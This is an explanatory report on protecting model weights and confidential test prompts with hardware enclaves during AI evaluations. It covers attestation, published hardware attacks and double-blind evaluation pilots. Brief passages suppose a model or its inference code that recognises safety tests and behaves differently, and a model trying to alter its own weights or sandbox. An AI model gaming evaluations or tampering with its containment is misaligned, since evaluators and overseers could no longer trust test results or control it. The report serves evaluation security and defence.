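Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that they do, but could not test this because no cloud provider offered them a Blackwell machine in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only the connections, and they did not test security. Verma and Drean say flatly that GPU memory is not encrypted. They are probably right. Their company sells AI services that run in enclaves, so they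 have little reason to understate the protection, and NVIDIA's white paper presents NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell without claiming the same for memory encryption. The white paper mentions keys for "GPU memories" once, but that passage also covers Hopper, which does not encrypt its GPU memory.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, is in production. NVIDIA says confidential computing on the NVL72 version covers a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the system encrypts every connection. The larger enclave is useful for the biggest models, which have up to a few trillion weights. Eight B200s together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, too little for a model with two trillion weights even at one byte each.

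| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU connection | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU–GPU connections | Unencrypted | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, 72 GPUs |
| GPU memory | Firewall only | Disputed, probably firewall only | Unclear |

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants an evaluator to test a model with 100 billion weights on a cloud company's Blackwell machine. The cloud company is the host, and none of the three parties fully trusts the others. The steps below largely follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design.

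**Agreeing on the program.** The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, runs test questions through it and returns only the scores. The program contains no secrets, including the model's weights, because anyone who obtains the enclave image can inspect its contents. The same program can therefore load different models. Both sides read the source code, build it and get the measurement 7f3a, which prevents either from secretly adding code to the finished program.

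**Encrypting the weights.** The developer encrypts the 200-gigabyte weight file and uploads it to the host's storage. The key stays in a key service, a system that holds keys and releases or uses them only under set conditions. If the host or a thief copies the file, they can't read the weights without the key. A thief might still keep the copy, hoping to steal the key or break the encryption years later.

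**Starting the enclave.** The host launches the program in a confidential virtual machine, which does not yet contain the weights. The CPU creates a memory key and measures the software, and the virtual machine checks the GPUs. The host can no longer read the CPU's memory or swap in a GPU whose protection is turned off.

When the enclave asks for the key, the key service sends a nonce and checks the signed report it receives. If the host has added a line to the program to save the decrypted weights to disk, the measurement is c210 instead of 7f3a, and the service refuses to release the key. It also refuses if the host runs the program on an imitation chip, which has no valid certificate, or replays yesterday's report, which has the wrong nonce. The service should also reject an enclave in debug mode, since the host could look inside it.

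**Releasing the key.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key with the public key in the report and sends it back. The message passes through the host's network, but the host cannot decrypt it.

The security of the weights also depends on where the key service runs. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own service, which may already support rules such as "release only to 7f3a". But an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account can change the rule and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave, and the cloud company could do the same. A developer who runs the service on its own machine avoids this risk, but has to build the service securely and check the reports correctly, which is hard. A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This takes even more engineering, because some enclaves have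 no permanent storage to keep a key in.

To run the model, the enclave decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs through the encrypted connection. The evaluator also checks the attestation report, then encrypts the test questions so that only the enclave can read them. Someone who taps the cable between the CPU and the GPUs learns neither the weights nor the questions.

An administrator may still be able to get inside the enclave. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that cloud companies often manage virtual machines with a tool called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential machine and act as its most powerful user. Memory encryption does not stop them, because they are then inside the enclave. The paper proposes measuring the application separately, giving the key only to the application, and disabling the functions that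 copy its memory. The agreed program could also leave out remote logins.

**Destroying the enclave.** When the scores are ready, the host shuts the enclave down. The CPU discards its memory key, and the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it, so the next customer can't recover leftover weights. The developer should then tell the key service to stop accepting 7f3a. Otherwise, if somebody later finds a flaw in that version, an attacker could start it again, pass attestation because the code is unchanged, and use the flaw to get the weights.

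The host can still shut the machine down at any time, and neither Intel nor NVIDIA tries to prevent this. A developer that hosted the machine could therefore end a test that was going badly, but the evaluator would notice.

### An enclave runs whatever the parties approved

Attestation proves that the approved program was loaded, but the developer still has to judge whether that program is safe. If the developer overlooked a function in the example program that saves a copy of the model to the evaluator's disk, the chip would still be genuine, the nonce fresh and the measurement correct. The key service would therefore release the key, and the evaluator would get a copy of the weights.

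The rule for ordinary use of a model is fairly simple: the program may use the weights only to compute outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only this case and explicitly excludes fine-tuning and research on a model's internals. Evaluators with white-box access want to do both. If the program returns any activation they ask for, they can try to work back to the weights, as in the four-number model. Letting them run their own code on the model is also a risk, because that code could print the weights directly.

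A program can also leak by accident. An evaluator's test file might exploit a bug in the code that reads it and take control of the enclave after the key has arrived. The attestation report would not change, because it describes the software as it was loaded. Trask and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which the enclave accepts remote logins and an administrator can change the code after the chip has signed the report.

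Reviewers must review everything in the enclave that could access the weights, including the operating system and large libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. This is easier for a program that returns scores than for an interactive research environment, where each added tool means more code to review.

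## What has to be trusted in the hardware

Even a carefully reviewed program protects the weights only if the machine under it behaves as expected. Asad and Grunseid write that hardware-based confidential computing lets an operator run a model without being able to read or alter it. For that to be true, the developer in the worked example has to rely on all of the following:

- The chip makers' signing keys are still secret, and nobody can forge the signatures.
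- The firmware that the chip makers keep closed has no serious flaws.
- Whoever checks the attestation report does so honestly and correctly.
- The settings and software that the host still controls give it no way into the enclave.
- Running the model has no side effects, such as timing differences or memory faults, that reveal secrets or let others in.
- Nobody hostile can touch the machine, or could before it was delivered.

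Since 2025, researchers have found exceptions to most of these, though not always on the chips that run large models.

### The vendor's keys

Someone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its attestation reports can sign a false report that gives the measurement 7f3a for a machine running different software. The developer's key service would then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

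AMD designed its chips so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. According to Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, each chip contains a root seed, from which the start-up code computes a chain of values:

*s*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

where H is again a hash function. In simplified form, firmware with version number *v* receives *s*ᵥ and derives its signing key from that. An attacker who takes over version 3 can hash *s*₃ to get *s*₂ and *s*₁, but cannot go the other way to *s*₄, and so cannot make the machine look as if it were running version 4. Anyone who has the root seed can compute every value in the chain.

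Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from processors of AMD's Milan generation, the first to offer SEV-SNP, using only software. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw AMD had acknowledged in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses. The attack requires full control of the host, including its stored firmware, but confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control. With the seed, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, so a compromised machine looks the same as a fully patched one. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, and a developer could refuse reports from chips of that generation.

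The vendor could also forge reports itself, because it knows either the signing key or the secret behind it (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that a government could secretly order Intel or AMD to hand over the keys for particular chips. The engineer admits that this is speculative. The legal tool mentioned, the national security letter, reaches only limited kinds of records, so a government would probably need a different order. American developers may not worry much about this, since their government has other ways to reach them, but a foreign evaluator with secret test questions might.

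Attestation also depends on signatures being hard to forge. AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve scheme that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could forge a report without access to a chip. The message that delivers the decryption key for the weights also relies on public-key cryptography, so someone who had recorded it and copied the encrypted weight file might be able to decrypt both later.

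Newer "post-quantum" standards are designed to resist quantum computers. To adopt them, chip vendors would have to change how their chips sign attestation reports, reissue their certificates and update the software that checks the reports. It is unclear when any vendor will finish.

### Firmware that outsiders cannot read

NVIDIA has published the source code of only one part of its confidential computing system, the driver component that runs in the operating system's kernel. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together how the rest works from patents, presentations and experiments on the H100, and had to speculate about the parts they could not test. They had less information than the inspectors in Banbury, who had Huawei's source code.

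NVIDIA's patents and a presentation differ on which security processor on the GPU produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, because users have to trust both processors anyway. They also could not examine confidential computing across several Hopper GPUs, which a large model needs, because NVIDIA had disabled it at the time.

The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This blocks firmware that the host has modified, but as Gu and colleagues point out, authentic firmware can still have vulnerabilities. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a follow-up study presented in 2026, still describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and "difficult to inspect". The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA after both studies. A developer who puts weights on these GPUs relies mostly on NVIDIA's own engineers to have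 found the serious mistakes.

### Who checks the report

In the worked example, the developer's own key service checked the attestation report. Cloud customers often leave some of this checking to the cloud company, which is a problem if that company is also the host the enclave is meant to keep out.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three largest clouds. Microsoft puts a layer of its own software inside the enclave, beneath the customer's operating system. Intel's main measurement covers this layer, and customers rely on the layer to measure their own software. Microsoft has published the source code, but customers cannot rebuild it to check that the same code is running. Google lets customers check Intel's report directly, but it publishes its start-up firmware only as a signed binary, without the source. Amazon's Nitro enclaves do not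 encrypt memory, and Amazon signs the reports. The paper concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator. Its author is an engineer at Ritual, which uses enclaves in its own product and so has no stake in discrediting them.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by renting a whole physical server and supplying all the software. It would still have to check everything the host passes to the enclave at start-up. The BadAML attack uses the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs, and a malicious host could use those programs to read and change the enclave's private memory. Intel's firmware can include the tables in the measurements, but this helps only if the developer knows the correct values. According to the Ritual engineer, Google does not publish signed values.

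### Flaws that vendors can patch

In 2026 researchers announced another attack, Fabricked, that lets a malicious host into AMD's enclaves without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it exploits the way the processor sets up memory routing during start-up. The researchers could read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the problem to a missing check in the security processor's firmware on some recent Zen 5 server chips. It rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and counts only a loss of integrity (an attacker could alter data), although the researchers also reported reading data, which is the greater danger for model weights. AMD has released or scheduled updates.

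After a flaw is disclosed, Intel uses a process it calls recovery of the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that users have to trust). Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the steps that machine owners must take after each disclosure, including several TDX flaws from 2025. A developer's key service can then refuse machines that have not been updated. This protects future evaluations, but not weights that an attacker copied before anyone knew of the flaw, because the developer cannot invalidate those copies the way a bank can reset leaked passwords.

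### Timing and other side channels

An enclave hides what is in memory, but the host can still observe how long operations take, which parts of memory are busy and how much power the chip uses. Researchers call these side channels. CPU vendors leave much of the problem to their customers. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for measuring such leaks, says the techniques are known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model, the list of attacks the product is supposed to stop. AMD has added features to Zen 5 that address some of these techniques. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets.

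Enclaves are usually used because the hypervisor isn't trusted, but their security can still depend on trusting whoever runs it. After a timing attack on Intel TDX in October 2025, the blockchain company Flashbots, which runs services in enclaves, concluded in *T-time attack analysis* that its products were not directly affected because they ran at cloud providers it trusted not to tamper with the hypervisor.

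GPUs also have timing channels. *PAGE404* (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre chip that joins a Hopper GPU to a CPU. Cloud companies can divide such a GPU into isolated partitions and rent them to different customers. The researchers identified the architecture of a language model running in one partition, and learned something about the prompt, from another partition, but they did not recover the weights. A developer would keep other customers off the chip by using all of it for an evaluation, which a large model would require anyway.

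Using separate GPUs does not always prevent leaks, because they may share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, measured small delays on one GPU while a language model ran on another. They used these delays to estimate the length of each answer, with a correlation of 0.99, and to detect refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy. The method required the model to send data to main memory continuously and to give shorter answers when it refused. Even then, the full method worked on only about two thirds of fresh runs, and one production system with irregular traffic did not leak measurably.

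Some safety tests measure refusals, so an outsider could learn part of the result. The weights are much harder to get this way. When Song and colleagues had a program on one GPU deliberately send data to another through the delays, the rate was 20 bits per second. At that speed, the 200-gigabyte weight file would take about 2,500 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. A host that already stores the encrypted file would need only the key to read the weights. The sending program would have to run inside the enclave, which is another reason to review the code there. Placing customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

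### Memory faults on GPUs

Other attacks alter data in memory instead of observing it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring cells, even ones it has no permission to access. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that this works on NVIDIA GPUs, with eight bits changed on an A6000, a workstation card.

Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto used such faults to take over a computer. Their attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), corrupts the GPU's page tables, which record where its data is stored. The attacker can then read and change anything in the GPU's memory, and can use flaws in NVIDIA's driver to control the rest of the machine. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the attack takes under 20 seconds on an A6000, even with the standard hardware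 defence against this kind of break-in switched on. NVIDIA has said it may update its security guidance.

The team also changed one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to roughly zero with almost no effect on speed. For an evaluation, this could matter as much as theft, because someone who made such a change unnoticed could make a dangerous model look incompetent.

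Error-correcting memory repairs isolated faults, but *GPUThor* (2026) caused so many that several often fell close together, which can defeat the correction. On four workstation cards, it changed 18,000 to 94,000 bits, compared with 19 to 658 for the earlier technique.

| Finding | Hardware tested | Shown on data-centre AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| *PAGE404*: timing across partitions | GH200 | Yes, on a Hopper-generation chip |
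| Song and colleagues: timing across GPUs | RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 Blackwell | No |
| *GPUHammer*: memory faults | A6000, RTX 3080, A100 | No: the A100 had no faults |
| *GPUBreach*: takeover through memory faults | A6000 | No |
| *GPUThor*: faults despite error correction | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | No |

The workstation cards in the Rowhammer studies use GDDR6 memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, which may be harder to attack. The older Rowhammer technique failed on an A100, but that is weak evidence that an H100 or B200 is immune. The A100 predates Hopper, and GPUThor improved on the older technique by a factor of 2,602 on the A6000.

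An attacker also has to run code on the GPU. In the worked example, only the agreed program runs there, so a host or another customer would have no obvious way to start an attack. An evaluator who brings custom GPU code for white-box research would be in a better position to try.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that requires physical access to the server. They placed a device between the processor and its memory modules to record the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but this team built one for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. They also needed to modify the operating system, which a host can already do.

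Server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. An observer who recognises repeated values can sometimes work out a secret without breaking the encryption. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, because the encryption changed with every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

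The consequences differed by vendor:

- On an Intel server with all its updates, the researchers extracted a key that certifies attestation. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports for software running without any protection.
- On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not hide the data from a device attached to the memory connection.
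- With NVIDIA, they did not break into the GPU. They passed its attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workload ran unprotected.

They could borrow the GPU's report because it shows only that a genuine GPU, with its protection on, answered the request. It does not show which computer the GPU is in. Software in the CPU enclave normally establishes that by setting up the encrypted link to the GPU itself, and the developer trusts this software because of the CPU's report. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore substitute any software, including a program that passes along another GPU's answer.

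For model weights, a forged attestation report is probably the main danger. A forged report with the measurement 7f3a would cause the key service to release the key, and the attacker could then decrypt the whole file on an ordinary machine without having to read the weights from memory traffic. Billions of varied weights would be a poor target for that kind of reading, because Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary for data with few possible values.

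### What the vendors promise

Intel acknowledged that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6, and repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fixes. It had given much the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about another attack that needs access to the motherboard.

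Vendors sometimes release updates for attacks they consider out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company did so in December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considered outside the threat model. TEE.fail is harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for better hardware, partly because the older, safer encryption was slow.

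Vendors fairly point out that they designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator provides the physical security, and never promised protection against an attacker who tampers with the hardware. This becomes a problem when others sell enclaves as a replacement for trust in the operator. NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who taps the cable between the CPU and the GPU, but its GPUs need an Intel or AMD enclave to work. The whole machine is therefore only as resistant to physical attack as its CPU.

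### Knowing where the machine is

TEE.fail led enclave users to look for proof of location. An ordinary attestation report shows that a chip is genuine but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's premises. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already suggested that an outside party could certify a machine's location. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines a certificate from the chip maker with one from the data centre's operator.

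Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simple version of this idea. The organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. Anyone who checks an attestation report also checks that the chip's identifier matches a certificate from an organisation they trust. An attacker who has extracted a key from their own machine fails this check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the attacker's chip, and the organisation has not signed a certificate for that chip. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel's enclaves. Sakurai works for Acompany, a Japanese company with a confidential computing laboratory, but has published the code for others to test.

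AMD can issue cloud companies special signing keys that show a report came from one of their machines. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the owner signs for the chip. The Ritual engineer wrote earlier in 2026 that Intel had not yet released the tools for it, but by September Sakurai was describing it as part of Intel's attestation software.

A single evaluation may not need any of these systems. The developer and the evaluator know which machine they intend to use, so the key service could accept reports only from that machine's processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend this kind of list of accepted processors as the stricter alternative to checking the location. If the listed processor is sound, the list also protects against borrowed GPU reports, because the approved software on that processor will set up a link only to a GPU that is actually attached.

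None of this helps if the attacker can reach the listed machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once the equipment is in place. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so a stranger has little chance of getting 15 minutes with the machine. An employee with a reason to open the rack has a better chance, and so does the cloud company.

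An enclave therefore does not fully remove the need to trust the host. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, called the goal of removing that need "a bad one" in remarks that the Ritual engineer quotes, since no layer of security has ever been perfect. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes it too expensive for a company to hand over customers' data when ordered to. Enclaves still reduce the number of people a developer has to worry about. On an ordinary server, any administrator, or any hacker with an administrator's password, can copy the weights remotely. With a patched enclave, they would have to find a new flaw, get help from the chip vendor or send someone to the machine. A physical attack also needs equipment and usually several people, any of whom might leave traces or talk.

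A developer would also want to know where the machine was before it reached the data centre. Someone with physical access to it during shipping could extract its signing key and use it later from anywhere, because the key would belong to a processor on the approved list. Sakurai leaves this risk to the organisation that owns the machine, which must control its own premises and suppliers. The owner can also reset an Intel server when installing it, which gives it a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. After that, the developer depends on the guards, the locked cage and an accurate record of everyone who has opened it.

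## Evaluations in which neither side sees the other's secrets

A hardware enclave protects its users only from people outside it, even when the machine is sound and the building is guarded. An evaluation puts the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions inside the same enclave, where memory encryption doesn't protect the two parties from each other. The developer's code has to read the questions to answer them, so it could also send the developer a copy. The evaluator's code could likewise send the evaluator a copy of the weights.

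In their paper on the double-blind pilot, Trask and colleagues illustrate this kind of evaluation with the millionaires' problem, a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer but neither will reveal a bank balance. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and use attestation to check that the enclave is running it before they send in their balances.

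This works because the program contains no secrets. The example with the measurement 7f3a relied on the same assumption, since the developer and the evaluator both read every line. In real evaluations, however, the inference code, which turns a prompt and the weights into an answer, may contain engineering that the developer guards almost as closely as the weights. The grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Each side would then have to approve code that it is not allowed to read.

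### Hidden code made of harmless parts

Trask and colleagues get around this by noting that secret code is made of parts that are not secret. A language model is mostly a long series of multiplications, additions and similar operations from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The developer wants to hide how it combines them. The developer can therefore show the evaluator most of its code and black out the rest, provided that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed allowlist. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not starting a network server.

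An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines when the developer submits them and certifies the result to the evaluator. If any of those lines contained an instruction to open a network connection, the code would fail the check. The evaluator cannot read the hidden part but knows that it has no direct way to send the questions out.

Protecting the developer is harder. The evaluator normally receives the results, so hidden grading code could leak weights without a network by copying them, a few at a time, into the supposed scores. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allowlist should also exclude functions that could leak the developer's intellectual property, but ordinary arithmetic is enough to disguise a weight as a score. Giving the grading code only the model's answers, not its weights, would presumably be safer.

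An allowlist also restricts only where data can go, not what the code computes. Using only permitted arithmetic, a developer could write inference code that refuses any request resembling a safety test, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The evaluator might approve this code along with the rest. To rule this out, the evaluator would need evidence that the same code and weights are used to serve the public.

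### From mock assets to shutdown

OpenMined's PySyft, the software from the Dailymotion trial, handles the exchange between the two sides. Suppose an evaluator has 500 confidential questions for a closed model. After the two sides agree to work together, one of them rents the enclave and starts it. In principle either side can do this, because the only extra power it gains is the ability to switch the machine off. Each side then asks the enclave for an attestation report.

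The evaluator has to write code for a model it has never seen, so the developer can upload a mock model that accepts and returns text in the same format as the real one. The evaluator downloads the mock model and debugs the grading code against it. The evaluator can likewise supply invented questions in the format of the real ones. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can name the interface, and both sides can skip this step.

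Next, each side uploads its code, with any redactions, and its real assets, which are the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Each then downloads the other's redacted code and the certificate about the hidden lines, and approves or rejects the code. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve, and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted the code. Finally, the enclave shuts down and erases anything left in it.

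Who receives the model's answers affects how well the test questions stay hidden. A model often repeats part of a question in its answer, so a developer who received the full answers could reconstruct much of the test. The developer would learn very little from a total score alone.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

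Neither organisation risked any secrets, because both used public substitutes. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Each organisation kept its assets and mock versions of them on its own server. The enclave was a third machine, on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services checked the attestation. The organisations also had to change their firewall rules so that the three machines would accept traffic from one another.

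With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing the computation and agreeing to it.

Neither figure is much help in estimating how long a real evaluation would take. The 71 seconds covered five rows of data and a tiny model. The other 27 minutes covered a review in which a mistake would have done no harm. A company about to load its best model would presumably read the code more slowly and involve its lawyers. The pilot's designers had also planned to measure the bureaucratic burden, the time each organisation took to collect its internal approvals, but they published no figure for it.

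The participants' feedback was more useful. The procedure had shown them a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something closer to the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. The researcher running the test could also see the model's full architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but no developer of a closed model would accept it. Redacting the code is one way to address this.

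### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 was the first to use an enclave to protect real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, supplied the test prompts, and AVERI carried out the evaluation. Everything ran on Google's cloud, and OpenMined's software managed the approvals.

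Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier class", which somewhat overstates its standing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, and it had been generally available since July 2025. Its weights were a real trade secret, but Google had more valuable ones. The model was small enough to run on a single 80 GB H100, so the pilot did not test the connections between GPUs that a larger model would need.

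The H100 was attached to a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Google used its Confidential Space product, which MLCommons' medical platform had already used to evaluate encrypted models for reading scans. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network.

The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had obtained them under strict non-disclosure terms and had not shared them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards, whose members included people from AVERI. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went into the enclave and decrypted the answers that came out, and its staff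 graded them.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government body, then ran a separate evaluation of the same model, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either evaluation, and neither evaluator saw the weights.

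Nobody published a score from either test. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore learned how the method works but not how safely the model behaves. The evidence that the prompts and weights stayed secret is also indirect. It comes from the design itself, and Trask and colleagues do not report that anyone tried to extract either.

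Most of the people describing the pilot also ran it. Half of the paper's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who is also at OpenMined. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. The people describing the pilot have still been fairly open about its weaknesses, and most of the criticisms below start from their admissions.

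### Google as developer, cloud company and verifier

The technical paper describes three gaps in the pilot's protections, so Isaac and colleagues overstated the protection when they announced that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

The first gap is in the inference code. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken more engineering than the project could take on, so some proprietary code stayed in. Nobody outside Google could inspect that code, and the allowlist could not cover it. The code ran inside the enclave, where memory encryption offers no protection against it. The part of the scheme designed for this situation was therefore only partly in use, which AVERI knew and accepted in advance.

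If the uninspected code had tried to send the prompts to Google, the operating system and the other software around it should have blocked the connection. But that operating system also came from Google. Google publishes the operating system's source code and the measurements it should produce, and outside parties have validated the build process. Still, no outsider can rebuild an identical copy, because each build requires private signing keys. In the earlier example, AVERI could see that the machine reported 7f3a, the value Google listed as correct, but could not independently derive 7f3a from the source code.

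Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, although under the paper's own rules each participant checks the report independently and nobody has to trust a central verification service. This also weakens the main argument for using an enclave. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could cheat its customers only by colluding with the chip maker, which they consider unlikely. But if the cloud company also does the checking, it could in principle cheat without Intel's help by approving a machine that should have failed.

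The machine was also in Google's own building, and the chip makers do not promise protection against someone who can open the server.

Keeping the prompts secret from Google therefore depended largely on Google itself. Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware would have stopped an ordinary administrator from reading the prompts in memory, but the company as a whole, if determined, would have had several ways around that protection.

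Trask and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that relying on Google's services "increases the trust placed in it", and promise to return to the problem in future work. They claim only that enclaves come close to making trust unnecessary. Their better defence is that the pilot was meant to prevent accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. In an ordinary API test, a mishandled log file could put the prompts into the next model's training data, whatever the contract says. In the pilot, someone at Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to get the prompts.

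Accidental leaks seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study as strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined, though the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances" of misuse and gives no fraction. Trask and colleagues also cite a paper that found such leaks raise scores more in larger models. For a benchmark like AILuminate, protection against accidental leaks is worth having even if it would not stop a determined company.

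It is worth less to a government with classified questions, although Isaac and colleagues name government bodies and cybersecurity tests as where the method will matter most. Such an evaluator should at least check the chip makers' reports itself. This may be the easiest weakness to fix, since the engineer at Ritual found that Google's cloud lets customers verify Intel's report directly. Replacing the proprietary inference code would take much longer, and the developer would have to do it.

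Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain the models under test. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the sandbox around it, they write, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. This seems optimistic, because an ordinary attestation report describes the software as it was loaded. The enclave would need to keep measuring itself while the model ran, and the paper does not describe how it would do so.

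The paper attributes the delays to legal agreements and code review, though it does not report how long they took. As in 2024, the hardware did not slow the work down.

### Results that the public can check

AVERI's findings went to Google in confidence, and an outsider who heard a score could not have verified it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that keeps the model and the test secret but publishes the result with proof of where it came from.

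An auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code *C* and the test data *D*. The auditor loads both into a new enclave in encrypted form, and the developer loads the encrypted model *M*. The code runs in a sandbox, so that it cannot tamper with the rest of the enclave, and produces a single overall result *R*. The enclave then issues an attestation, which in simplified form is

*A* = Sign(*m*, H(*M*), H(*C*), H(*D*), H(*R*)),

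where *m* is the enclave's measurement and H is again a hash function. The attestation goes into a public log. Anyone can then confirm that this model got this result on this test, without seeing the model or the questions.

The published hash also ties the audit to the model that people use. Under the protocol, the developer also serves its customers from an enclave, which hashes the weights at startup and runs only if they match the audited ones. Each customer can get a signed record linking the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The Gemini pilot had no published equivalent, so a reader of the paper cannot tell whether AVERI tested the same weights that Google's public servers load. A model that recognises tests on its own would still pass both checks. The protocol is also demanding for developers, who would have to run their public service inside enclaves.

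Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. Nitro offered only ordinary processors and limited memory, so they used a small open model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, and rounded each weight to four bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

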